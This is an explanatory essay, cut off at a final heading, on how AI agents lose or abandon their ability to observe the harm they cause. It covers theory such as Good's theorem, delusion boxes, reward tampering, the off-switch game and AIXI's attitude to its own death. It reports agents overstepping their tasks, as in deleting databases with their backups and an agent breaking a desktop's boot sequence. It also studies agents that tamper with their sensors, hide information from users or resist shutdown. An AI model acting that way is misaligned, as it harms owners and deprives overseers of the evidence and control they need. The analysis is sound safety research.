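Suppose a company backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes the live copy at noon. If the backup survives, the company can list every record that existed at midnight, and only the morning's changes are uncertain. If the agent deletes the backup too, the company has to piece the records together from other sources, such as customers' emails, payment receipts and whatever the agent read before the deletion. The agent's transcript may contain table names and the results of a few queries, but not rows the agent never looked at. Unless these sources hold everything the backup did, deleting the backup destroys some of the evidence of what was lost.

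A backup is unusual because it is both evidence and remedy. The leak sensor is only evidence, and it helps only if someone can still shut off the water. If the drilling robot left the sensor working but broke the shutoff valve, it would receive the alarm and the leak would still cost 100. Similarly, an agent that deletes a database and its backups knows about the harm, but that knowledge is much less useful because no one can restore the data from the backups.

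A second report, from September 2026, is much weaker evidence. A developer said that an agent had deleted 48,218 files and the means of recovering them, and that it had detected the data loss. The developer later deleted the report, so it can illustrate the problem but can't show how often it occurs.

The exact figure, if accurate, implies that a list of the files or a log of the deletion lasted long enough for someone to count them. If that record included names and sizes, the developer could tell which documents to ask colleagues for. If it also included checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, the developer could confirm that a copy found elsewhere was identical to the lost file. None of this information would be enough to reconstruct a file that had no other copy.

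In deletions like these, an agent may be certain that it deleted something but have no way to tell how much harm it did. It could have deleted a folder of temporary files or the only copy of a customer's records, and it would need to know which to decide how urgently to alert someone.

### Agents that cut off their own access

The evidence that AI agents cut off their own remote access is anecdotal. The best-documented possible case is from 2024 and involves Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* quotes his account to the technology site The Register. Shlegeris had written a program that let Anthropic's model Claude run commands on his laptop and read their output, and he asked Claude to open a secure connection to his desktop computer. He expected it to stop once it found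 the machine, but it went on to examine the system and decided to update its software.

According to Neowin, the updates included the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the agent damaged the bootloader, the program that starts it. After a restart, the desktop no longer booted. Shlegeris had noticed the agent going beyond its task and was "amused enough to just let it continue".

Neither report describes what the agent observed after the restart. The agent was working on the desktop over a connection from the laptop, so when the desktop failed to boot, the agent presumably lost access to it but kept running on the laptop.

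Silence from a computer that should be restarting becomes informative over time, unlike silence from a dead leak sensor, because a healthy computer eventually comes back online. At first the agent learns nothing, since a healthy machine and a broken one are equally silent. Suppose one update in ten breaks the machine, and a healthy machine comes back within five minutes 95% of the time. After five minutes of silence, the probability that the update broke it is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. The agent can therefore infer that something is probably wrong even without access. But it can't read the error on the desktop's screen, so it can't tell whether the bootloader, the kernel or the network is at fault, and it can't repair any of them over the lost connection.

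In a more recent complaint, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger reports more than $10,000 in costs after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-6 Sol, was only supposed to restart a server. Systemd starts and manages the other services on many Linux machines, often including the one that accepts remote logins, so breaking it could easily lock an agent out. But this single user's bug report doesn't establish that the agent lost its connection.

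## When an agent has reason to keep watching

The Cruise car and the Gemini agent had nothing to gain from losing sight of the harm they did. An agent could also give up a sensor deliberately, because it scores better without one or because something else is worth more. There is a simple argument that a well-designed agent would rarely do this:

1. The agent's objective depends on the state of the world.
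2. Its model of the world is correct, including the part about its own sensors.
3. For such an agent, free information never lowers the expected value of its choices.
4. It therefore keeps its sensors unless losing them buys something.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the claim about free information in 1967. The rest of the argument is less secure, and it covers only the agent's need for the information, though others might need it too.

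### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose an action a without knowing the state s, and its payoff will be u(a, s). Before choosing, it can look at a signal o. P(s, o) is the probability that this state and this signal occur together. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one action for every signal, so the most it can expect is

maxₐ Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o) u(a, s)

An agent that looks can pick a separate action for each signal, and expects

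Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, o) u(a, s)

Let a* be the best action without looking. After any signal, a* is still available, so the best action for that signal does at least as well as a*. This holds for every signal, so an agent that looks expects to do at least as well overall as one that doesn't. As Ahmed and Salow put it in *Don’t Look Now*, "the sum of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the sums". The two sums are equal only if a single action is best whatever the signal.

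The value of a sensor's information is the difference between the average loss without the sensor and the average loss with it. Once the robot has drilled, someone has to decide whether to shut off the water. Suppose the chance of a leak is 0.1, and a leak causes a loss of 10 if they shut off the water and 100 if they don't. Shutting it off needlessly causes a loss of 20. With no signal, it's better to leave the water on, which loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, than to shut it off, which loses 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. With a perfect sensor, they shut it off only when there is a leak, and the average loss falls to 0.1 × 10 = 1. The sensor is therefore worth 9, which is the 0.1 chance of a leak times the 90 that a warning saves.

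The sensor would be worth less if acting without it led to smaller losses. If a needless shut-off caused a loss of only 2, shutting off the water after every hole would lose 2.8 on average, and the sensor would reduce that loss by only 1.8.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar results to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson. Torsell also reports that Good treated consulting one's own records as another observation, so the theorem covers a software agent reading a log it already has.

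#### What the proof assumes

An agent is guaranteed a reason to keep watching only if looking is free and leaves the payoffs unchanged, and if the agent maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that AI agents will meet the last two conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will at best approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will face some choices in which it should refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also prefer not to look, because the evidence could mislead it.

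How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the robot controls the water valve and sometimes confuses alarms with silence. When it reads the sensor correctly, it loses 1 on average, and when it gets the reading backwards, it loses 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Ignoring the sensor loses 10. The robot does better ignoring the sensor only if it gets more than a third of its readings backwards.

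Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position. A bettor can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, odd and even are equally likely, so neither ticket is worth buying. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the bettor buys the "even" ticket and loses. A glance makes the losing ticket seem worth buying at every position, so a bettor who looks always loses 60 cents.

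The example requires a bettor who doesn't know exactly what the glance revealed, because anyone who knew that it ruled out every position except 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be uncertain about their own evidence in this way. A program that stores its sensor readings can usually look up which one it received, so this uncertainty is probably a smaller problem for the drilling robot than its objective is.

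### Objectives that reward a dead sensor

Suppose the owner penalizes the robot only for leaks that the sensor reports. Fast drilling then scores 12, because the dead sensor reports nothing, and slow drilling scores 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5. Fast drilling is now ahead by 7, whereas slow drilling was ahead by 3 when the score counted the owner's actual losses.

The robot would have a reason to disable the sensor even if speed were worth nothing. If it could cut the wire while drilling slowly, its score would rise from 5 to 6, but the owner's expected result would fall from 5 to −4.

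In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau generalize the problem with a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. The world's output, oₑ, passes through a function d that the agent can reprogram, and the agent receives d(oₑ). At first, d leaves its input unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask what four kinds of agent would do with the box. All four are idealized learners based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an optimal agent that no computer could run exactly.

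| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal it receives | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined on its observations, the sooner the better | Sends itself the shortest run of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Sends itself a predictable sequence |
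| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Avoids constant use of the box |

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it would get without using the box. If it tries the box, it expects at least p. If it doesn't, it expects at most pr + (1 − p), since its reward can't exceed 1. Trying the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r). For an agent that normally averages 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds, and for one that averages 0.9 it is about 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is confident enough. They present this as an argument rather than a full proof.

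The reward-seeking agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it may still know what is happening outside. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can no longer observe the world, because they have to replace the signal from it with their own. The drilling robot can't remove its penalty without also losing its only information about the pipe, because a single wire carries both.

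In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less incentive to corrupt its observations when the reward function also uses them, because the agent may need accurate observations to earn later rewards. If the reward function has a separate input, the agent can corrupt that input without affecting its own observations. For example, a robot with its own moisture probe could disable the owner's sensor, which determines its reward, and still get the readings it needs.

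#### Scoring the state instead

The usual reply is to define the objective on states, or on the agent's model of them. Hibbard proposed learning a model first and then scoring what it implies, and tested the idea on a small artificial world. Three on-off variables step through a repeating cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables, can overwrite what it sees, and earns a point whenever its guess matches the third.

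Hibbard proved that this agent would not tamper with its observations. Overwriting them wouldn't change the hidden variable, and the agent's guesses would get worse as it missed disruptions. After 69 steps without looking, the cycle would more likely than not have been disrupted at least once. This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's results, which concern agents whose utility depends only on observations.

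Hibbard acknowledges several limits. The demonstration consists of examples, so it doesn't cover every agent of this type. The designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match the wrong thing in the model or nothing at all. Constant observation is also useful in this world only because of the 1% disruptions. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would have no reason to keep observing.

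A state-based objective can even reward self-deception, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows with a counterexample. The setting of the delusion box is part of the state, so a utility function can reward states in which the box displays a high score. An owner who told the drilling robot to keep the leak panel dark would be making this mistake, since a dark panel is a real fact about the building. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the box's setting. To meet that assumption, someone has to write the robot's objective in terms of the pipe, not the panel.

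Everitt and colleagues consider rewards based on the agent's beliefs. This requires a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly and observations that sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. A designer can then withhold the reward until success is clear. Suppose the owner rewards the robot only once its belief in a leak falls below 1%. After fast drilling, the belief stays at 10% and the robot gets no reward. If the robot drills slowly and the sensor that misses 5% of leaks stays silent, the belief falls to 0.55% and the robot gets the reward. Under this rule, the robot needs evidence to get the reward, whether or not that evidence is worth drilling slowly for.

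#### A correct objective with a wrong model

A robot with the right objective can still drill fast because it's wrong about its wiring. If it expects the sensor to keep working, it values fast drilling at 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 11. If it gives probability q to a power cut, it values fast drilling at 11 − 9q, which exceeds the 5 for slow drilling when q is below two-thirds. A robot that thinks a power cut is 60% likely would therefore drill fast, expecting 5.6 when the true average is 2. It would do so even though it counts the likely loss of the sensor against fast drilling.

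In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that the approach requires an accurate model and observes that inaccurate models cause serious failures much simpler than self-deception. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die while drying their hair.

### When a correct agent gives up its sensor

Now suppose the robot's objective is the owner's actual losses and its model is correct. A perfect sensor is worth 9 and drilling fast is worth an extra 6, so the robot keeps the sensor and comes out 3 ahead. If leaks were half as common, the sensor would be worth 4.5. Fast drilling would then average 7 and slow drilling 5.5, so the robot would cut the power, which would be the right choice by the owner's figures even though it would miss a leak in one wall out of 20.

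The result changes more sharply if nobody can repair a leak. Suppose the shut-off valve has rusted open, so a leak causes a loss of 100 whether or not the alarm sounds.

| | Leak can be repaired | Leak can't be repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the sensor | 0.1 × 90 = 9 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
| Drill fast | 2 | 2 |
| Drill slowly | 5 | −4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

With the valve stuck, the robot should drill fast and lose the sensor. The sensor would still have provided 0.469 bits about the leak, but no later choice depends on that information, so the robot would give up the sensor for any gain, however small. If losing it gained nothing, the robot would be indifferent, and a small estimation error or an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could determine whether it kept the sensor.

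Good goals and a correct model therefore ensure only that an agent values observation as much as it helps with later decisions. When harm is irreversible, observing it may not help with any later decision, so the agent may not preserve its ability to observe, even if the harm is severe.

Having more walls to drill can restore some of the value of keeping watch. Suppose that half of all buildings have pipes behind the walls, where each hole causes a leak with probability 0.2, and the other half have none. The average probability is still 0.1. An alarm at the first wall proves that the building has pipes, and the robot should then stop drilling, because another fast hole would average 12 − 20 = −8. Silence lowers the risk at the next wall to about 8.9%. A robot with this information averages 2.8 at each later wall, compared with 2 for one that always drills fast. If at least eight walls remain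 after the first, the gain of 0.8 per wall covers the 6 lost by drilling the first hole slowly. A robot that plans one wall at a time wouldn't count this gain.

### Reading the incentive from a diagram

We can often tell whether an agent could have a reason to observe something before knowing any probabilities or payoffs. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, do this with a diagram whose arrows connect chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. An agent has an observation incentive for something if some policy that depends on it does strictly better than every policy that doesn't.

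The test for an observation incentive considers payoffs that can be reached by following the arrows forward from the decision. If observing a variable could give the agent more information about such a payoff, given the decision and what the agent already knows, then at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs makes the variable worth observing. Otherwise, there is no observation incentive.

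One example is a program that recommends how many calories to eat. The best answer depends on the user's physical activity, which the program can't measure directly, so a step count from a fitness tracker is useful. An estimate of walking distance calculated from that count adds no information.

For the person deciding whether to shut off the water, the diagram has three important arrows:

- leak → alarm
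- leak → loss
- shut-off → loss

The shut-off and the leak both affect the loss, and the alarm gives information about the leak, so the alarm may be worth hearing. If the valve is stuck, the arrow from the shut-off to the loss disappears, so the decision affects no payoff and there is no incentive to observe the alarm. This matches the values of 9 and 0, although the diagram alone can't show whether 9 is enough to outweigh the benefit of speed.

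The test doesn't apply to anything the decision itself affects. When the robot decides to drill, it can't yet observe the leak that drilling will cause, so the test can only be applied to the leak at the robot's next decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the method to certain problems with several decisions. The extended method repeatedly removes information links that can't carry anything useful, because removing one link may make another useless.

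A diagram can also help rule out a motive for tampering. When the scoring is correct, the alarm can affect the loss only through the decision to shut off the water, so the robot's only reason to influence the alarm is to make it more informative. Penalizing the robot for reported leaks adds an arrow directly from the alarm to the score, so the robot may have a reason to silence the alarm. Everitt and colleagues stress in their work on reward tampering that such diagrams can establish only that an incentive is absent. A robot with no reason to silence the alarm may still cut the alarm's power to drill fast.

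### When someone else needs the information

A sensor that is useless to the robot may still be useful to people. Suppose nobody can stop the leak, but a tenant who hears the alarm can move belongings worth 70 out of the way. A reported leak then costs 30 instead of 100. Slow drilling averages 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 3, compared with 2 for fast drilling. A robot that considers only its own later choices would value the sensor at zero and wrongly choose fast drilling. Similarly, the Cruise car had no further use for its recording of the collision, but the company's staff needed it to correct their account.

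A person can also be the source of the agent's information. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that doesn't know exactly what a person wants can propose an action and let the person veto it. Neth retells an example in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

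This incentive shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the hotel's value is spread between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might also mishear Alice. With these values, if it confused yes and no in more than about 1.2% of her answers, booking without asking would be better. An assistant can therefore fully share Alice's goals and still have very little reason to keep listening to her. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the person knows whether the action is good for them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the AI has information the person lacks, even an optimal assistant to a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids being shut down.

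#### Helping a person by hiding things

Emmons and colleagues study assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal but only the person knows exactly what it is. The assistant interferes if its action leaves the person less informed than another action with the same physical effects and immediate reward would have. The researchers prove that in some of these games, the best possible assistant has to interfere.

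In the main example, an engineer wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. There are ten versions, but only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The engineer sees a list of available versions and picks one, scoring 1 if it works and 0 otherwise. The assistant knows which versions are compatible. It can't send the engineer a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose four are available and one works. An engineer who picks at random from the full list scores 0.25 on average. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, the engineer always scores 1.

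Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, although it seems to imply that the engineer would do best with the full list. The theorem compares having a signal with not having it while everything else stays the same, but here the list also has to convey what the assistant knows. If the assistant never removed anything, the engineer would learn which versions were available but nothing about which of them worked.

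Emmons and colleagues reconcile the two results by applying their definition to the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. Removing a version, considered as a single action, only takes information away. But if the engineer knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the engineer can tell from the shortened list which available versions work, so neither the full list nor the shortened one is a noisy version of the other.

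They prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at this level. If a more informative policy has the same physical effects, the assistant can adopt it, and the person can ignore or blur the extra information and act as before. This is essentially the argument behind Good's theorem, applied to a team.

The assistant also has no need to hide anything if it can freely communicate everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is enough in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. Without such messages, the benefit of hiding depends on what else the engineer wants to do. An engineer who takes the shortened list as complete may install the right version today, but will be wrong about what's available if they later upgrade the rest of the machine.

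Emmons and colleagues find two further reasons for interference. One is to learn what the person wants. An assistant could present one of two similar machines as a different type and watch which one the person chooses. This counts as interference even at the level of the whole policy. An optimal pair of strategies could avoid it, but the person would have to signal their preferences by making choices that are otherwise worse. This reason for interference disappears if the person can state their preferences directly.

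The other reason is human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the better setting and its value, while a short summary gives only the better setting. In the paper's model, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. With the manual, they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1, and average about 3.86. With the summary, they treat the better setting as worth 4, its average value, and average about 3.93. The gain is small and depends heavily on the model of human error, which the paper doesn't test on people.

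In a simulated game with five products, Emmons and colleagues varied how much the assistant knew that the person didn't. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered their shared reward. As its private information grew, hiding more products became worthwhile, but only up to a point, because each hidden product also removed information that only the person had. The researchers suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For the CUDA list, the assistant could state how many versions it has hidden and offer an option to show them.

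## Actions that end the agent's own observations for good

A robot with a broken leak sensor can still act on its beliefs. If it controls the water valve and a needless shut-off adds a loss of only 2, it can close the valve after every hole and reduce its average loss from 10 to 2.8. If the drill also cuts the robot's power, its last belief about the pipe is just as accurate, but the robot can't act on it, so the average loss stays at 10.

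An action that stops the agent prevents it from making later choices as well as later observations. Most of the theory about such actions concerns AIXI, the idealized agent on which Ring and Orseau based their four learners.

### AIXI and the missing probability

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. After each percept, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced a different one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the full rule for the action at step k:

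aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q that outputs exactly these observations and rewards when given the agent's actions. The bracket is the total reward from now until the final step, m. The alternating "max" and "Σ" mean that AIXI picks the best action at each step and averages over the percepts that might follow.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the weighted environments, though another agent may do better in a particular one. Theorems about AIXI describe ideal learning and planning, so real systems may behave differently.

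Some of AIXI's programs produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI can't exclude them. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), keeping them is useful because the resulting class of predictors contains universal ones. A universal predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other predictor in the class gives it.

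The cost is that the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete set of probabilities a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

L = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | history, a)

Here ν(e | history, a) is the probability of percept e after the history so far and action a. Suppose the robot is about to drill near its own power cable, and its hypotheses assign 85% probability to silence and 10% to an alarm. The loss is the remaining 5%, which is not assigned to any percept.

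### Why stopping is worth zero

AIXI chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again. The probabilities it assigns to possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this shortfall, called semimeasure loss, as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step.

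For an agent that maximizes expected reward, a death that ends its history is provably equivalent to entering a state it can never leave and in which every reward is 0. The expected value adds up rewards only over histories that continue, so a history that has ended contributes nothing more.

Whether zero is attractive depends on the alternative. Suppose an agent can either run for ten more steps or stop at once.

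| Rewards | Run for ten steps | Stop at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 per step | 1 | 0 | Run |
| −0.1 per step | −1 | 0 | Stop |
| −0.1 per step while running, −0.2 per step after stopping | −1 | −2 | Run |

The second row subtracts 0.2 from each reward in the first. In standard reinforcement learning, such a shift doesn't change which action is best, because it affects every option equally. Here it lowers the value of running by 2 and leaves the value of stopping at 0. In the third row, the designer gives the stopped state an explicit reward and shifts that too, which restores the original preference.

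Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain, immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The arithmetic applies to any agent that adds up rewards until its run ends. If an owner subtracts 0.1 from the drilling robot's reward each minute to make it hurry, the robot could have a reason to drill through its own power cable and end the run.

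Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct is a hard design problem. I think this problem is serious because the agent's rewards don't favor stopping in a way that spares its surroundings, so it would wreck a shared server if that were the only way to stop.

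### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI has to estimate how dangerous its environment is. Suppose an agent initially considers it equally likely that it is in a safe world or in a dangerous one where it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Its probability of surviving n steps is 1 in the safe world and 0.9ⁿ in the dangerous one.

| Steps survived | Belief that the world is dangerous | Estimated risk of the next step |
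|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 44 | 1% | 0.1% |

If the world is in fact dangerous, the true risk is 10% in every row.

Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI survives forever, its estimate of its chance of dying converges to zero, whatever the true risk. They compare the true, risky environment with a safe copy in which the percept probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Each time AIXI survives a risky step, its belief shifts toward the safe copy. Only its own death could shift its belief the other way, and it can't update after dying.

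Each update is correct. If half of all worlds were safe, about 99% of the agents still running after 44 steps would be in a safe one. But in the dangerous world, about one agent in a hundred would also get that far, and it would be almost sure it was safe. An engineer watching 100 agents in that world would see about ten stop at the first step, which is evidence of danger that the agents themselves don't have.

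The effect applies only to risks the agent takes. In an example from the paper, the agent can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so its experience is the same whether or not the cliff is deadly, and it can keep believing that a jump would kill it. Similarly, a robot that always drills far from its power cable keeps its original estimate of the danger, while one that drills close to the cable and survives becomes less cautious.

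### Missing probability as ignorance

The loss may have nothing to do with death, because a program that stops producing output may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match the agent's chance of dying.

They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. In the drilling example, the missing 5% could belong to silence, to an alarm, or partly to each. The probability of silence is therefore between 85% and 90%, and that of an alarm is between 10% and 15%. The set of all distributions that fit is a credal set.

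Wyeth and Hutter get a single value from this set with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities aren't additive. Here it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so using it is a form of pessimism.

This gives AIXI's usual value function when rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death. With negative rewards, the two readings differ. If the lowest possible reward is −0.1, ten steps of missing predictions have a value of −1, so the agent in the earlier table gains nothing by stopping. Adding a constant to every reward also no longer changes the agent's choices, because it shifts every distribution's expected value by the same amount.

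Assuming the worst can make an agent take more risks. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. The first step has weight ½, and each later step has half the weight of the one before.

| Policy | Loss read as death | Loss read as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
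| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The only possible rewards here are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after a loss gives a reward of 1 at every step. This adds 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, making it higher than the safe policy's. If the loss is a chance of death, the agent chooses wrongly because it counts rewards it won't be there to receive.

The ignorance reading also can't reproduce every utility function available under the death reading. Under the death reading, a designer can give any value to a history that ends, for instance by counting "finished the job, then shut down" as a success. The Choquet integral instead requires an ended history to be worth as much as its worst continuation. Its advantage is that if a computation can approximate the utilities and probabilities from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This isn't true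 in general under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

### Agents that can't represent their own destruction

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them contains AIXI as a machine that something could crush. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. Like the player, AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its rule for choosing actions.

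Critics have argued that a robot built this way might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. The dialogue *The problem with AIXI* considers several repairs, including adding a special "death" percept that repeats forever. But a program that predicts a switch to this new percept is more complex than at least one program that predicts no switch, so an agent that has never seen the percept has little reason to expect it. The dialogue compares the agent to someone who keeps getting burned while making toast, and who has reason to expect another burn but not the end of the universe.

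Another repair is to punish the robot whenever it approaches a cliff. The robot may learn that punishments come only when a person's hand is near a button, and then test the edge when nobody is around. It might also assign some probability to there being a large reward at the bottom.

Commenters on the dialogue reply that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. According to one commenter, Hutter's view is that an agent would form a model of its body by watching its actions through its camera. Another says that an agent running on several machines that share data could learn that destroying one machine ends its observations and actions at that location.

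These replies show that AIXI could give death some probability, but that probability must also be high enough to affect its choice. An agent expecting ten more steps with a reward of +0.1 each loses only 0.01 in expected reward from a 1% chance of death, so it would still drop the anvil for any expected gain above 0.01. The agent with several machines is better off because it can lose one and learn from the loss.

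Researchers have also tried to include the agent in its own model, most directly by having it predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail when an adversary chooses the actions, even if each percept just copies the last action. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem for deterministic environments. The agent's own choices might never produce the adversarial sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open how well the approach would work in practice.

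*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis such an agent considers is a whole universe that contains the agent, so the hypotheses could in principle include a universe in which an anvil crushes it. But the paper's main results concern how these agents predict and cooperate with one another, and they don't establish that an agent would avoid the anvil.

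### Harm after the last observation

Even an agent that expects to stop may give no weight to what happens afterward. Suppose fast drilling cuts the robot's own power as well as the sensor's, and the owner gives the robot its reward of 12 for the hole just before it stops. A robot that adds up the rewards it receives scores slow drilling at 5 and fast drilling at 12, because any penalty for a leak would arrive after the robot stops.

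Having more work to do can hide the problem. If the robot has three walls to drill, drilling the first one fast earns 12 and ends its run, while drilling two slowly and the last one fast earns 5 + 5 + 12 = 22. It would therefore drill slowly until the last wall and then drill fast. It would drill the first two walls slowly only to protect its later rewards, and a leak after it stopped would still not affect its total reward.

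An agent whose utility is defined on states instead of observations may still ignore what happens after its last observation. Hibbard proposed defining utility on the agent's model of its environment, but in his formal definition the agent still sums utility over histories of actions and observations. If the history ends, later states of the world add nothing to the sum. To count them, the utility has to cover what the model predicts will happen after the last observation.

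The robot also needs to know that it will stop running. If it expects to keep running with a working sensor, it assumes it will detect any leak in time to shut off the water. The table gives the value it would assign to fast drilling in each case.

| What the robot counts | Expects to keep running | Expects to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards received before it stops | 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 11 | 12 |
| The building's condition, including afterward | 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 11 | 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 2 |

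Only the robot in the bottom right cell prefers slow drilling. The robot in the bottom left cell values the right thing, but it is wrong about what will happen to it. Making utility depend on a model of the world therefore doesn't guarantee that the self-modeling problem disappears. A commenter on *The problem with AIXI* suggests that the problem would disappear, because the agent could then find itself in that model.

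One drawback of caring about the world after the last observation is that it can give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. After drilling slowly, a robot that would shut off the water if the alarm sounded saves the owner 9 on average by staying on. If the owner switches it off early, the owner loses that protection unless someone else is listening for the alarm and can close the valve.

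## Learning when the harm is never reported

Until now, the drilling robot has known how often a hole causes a leak and what a leak costs. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to find these things out by trying actions. It receives a reward after each one and comes to prefer the actions that have brought higher rewards.

Suppose the robot drills hundreds of walls and keeps an average reward for each speed, and someone reconnects the leak sensor after every job. The owner's software subtracts only the leaks that the sensor reports, so the robot records a reward of 12 for every hole it drills fast. Its average for slow drilling settles near the true value of 5, but its average for fast drilling stays at 12 however many walls it drills, although the true value is 2. More practice usually corrects a wrong estimate, but here it makes the robot more confident in the wrong estimate.

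An agent can stay wrong in this way even if it reasons correctly about everything it sees. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) calls this a steady state, in which the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and what it observes afterward leaves those beliefs unchanged. In one example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Skipping the ritual once would prove the tribe wrong, but by its own beliefs the ritual is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 0, so nobody ever skips it. In another example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. Unlike the tribe, the governor discovers his mistake, because he can see the snakes multiplying.

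Halpern and colleagues also model an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete and puts a value on being surprised. This gives the agent a reason to experiment, but mainly when its familiar options look poor. The drilling robot would have little reason to experiment, because fast drilling looks like its best option.

### Games that no learner can master

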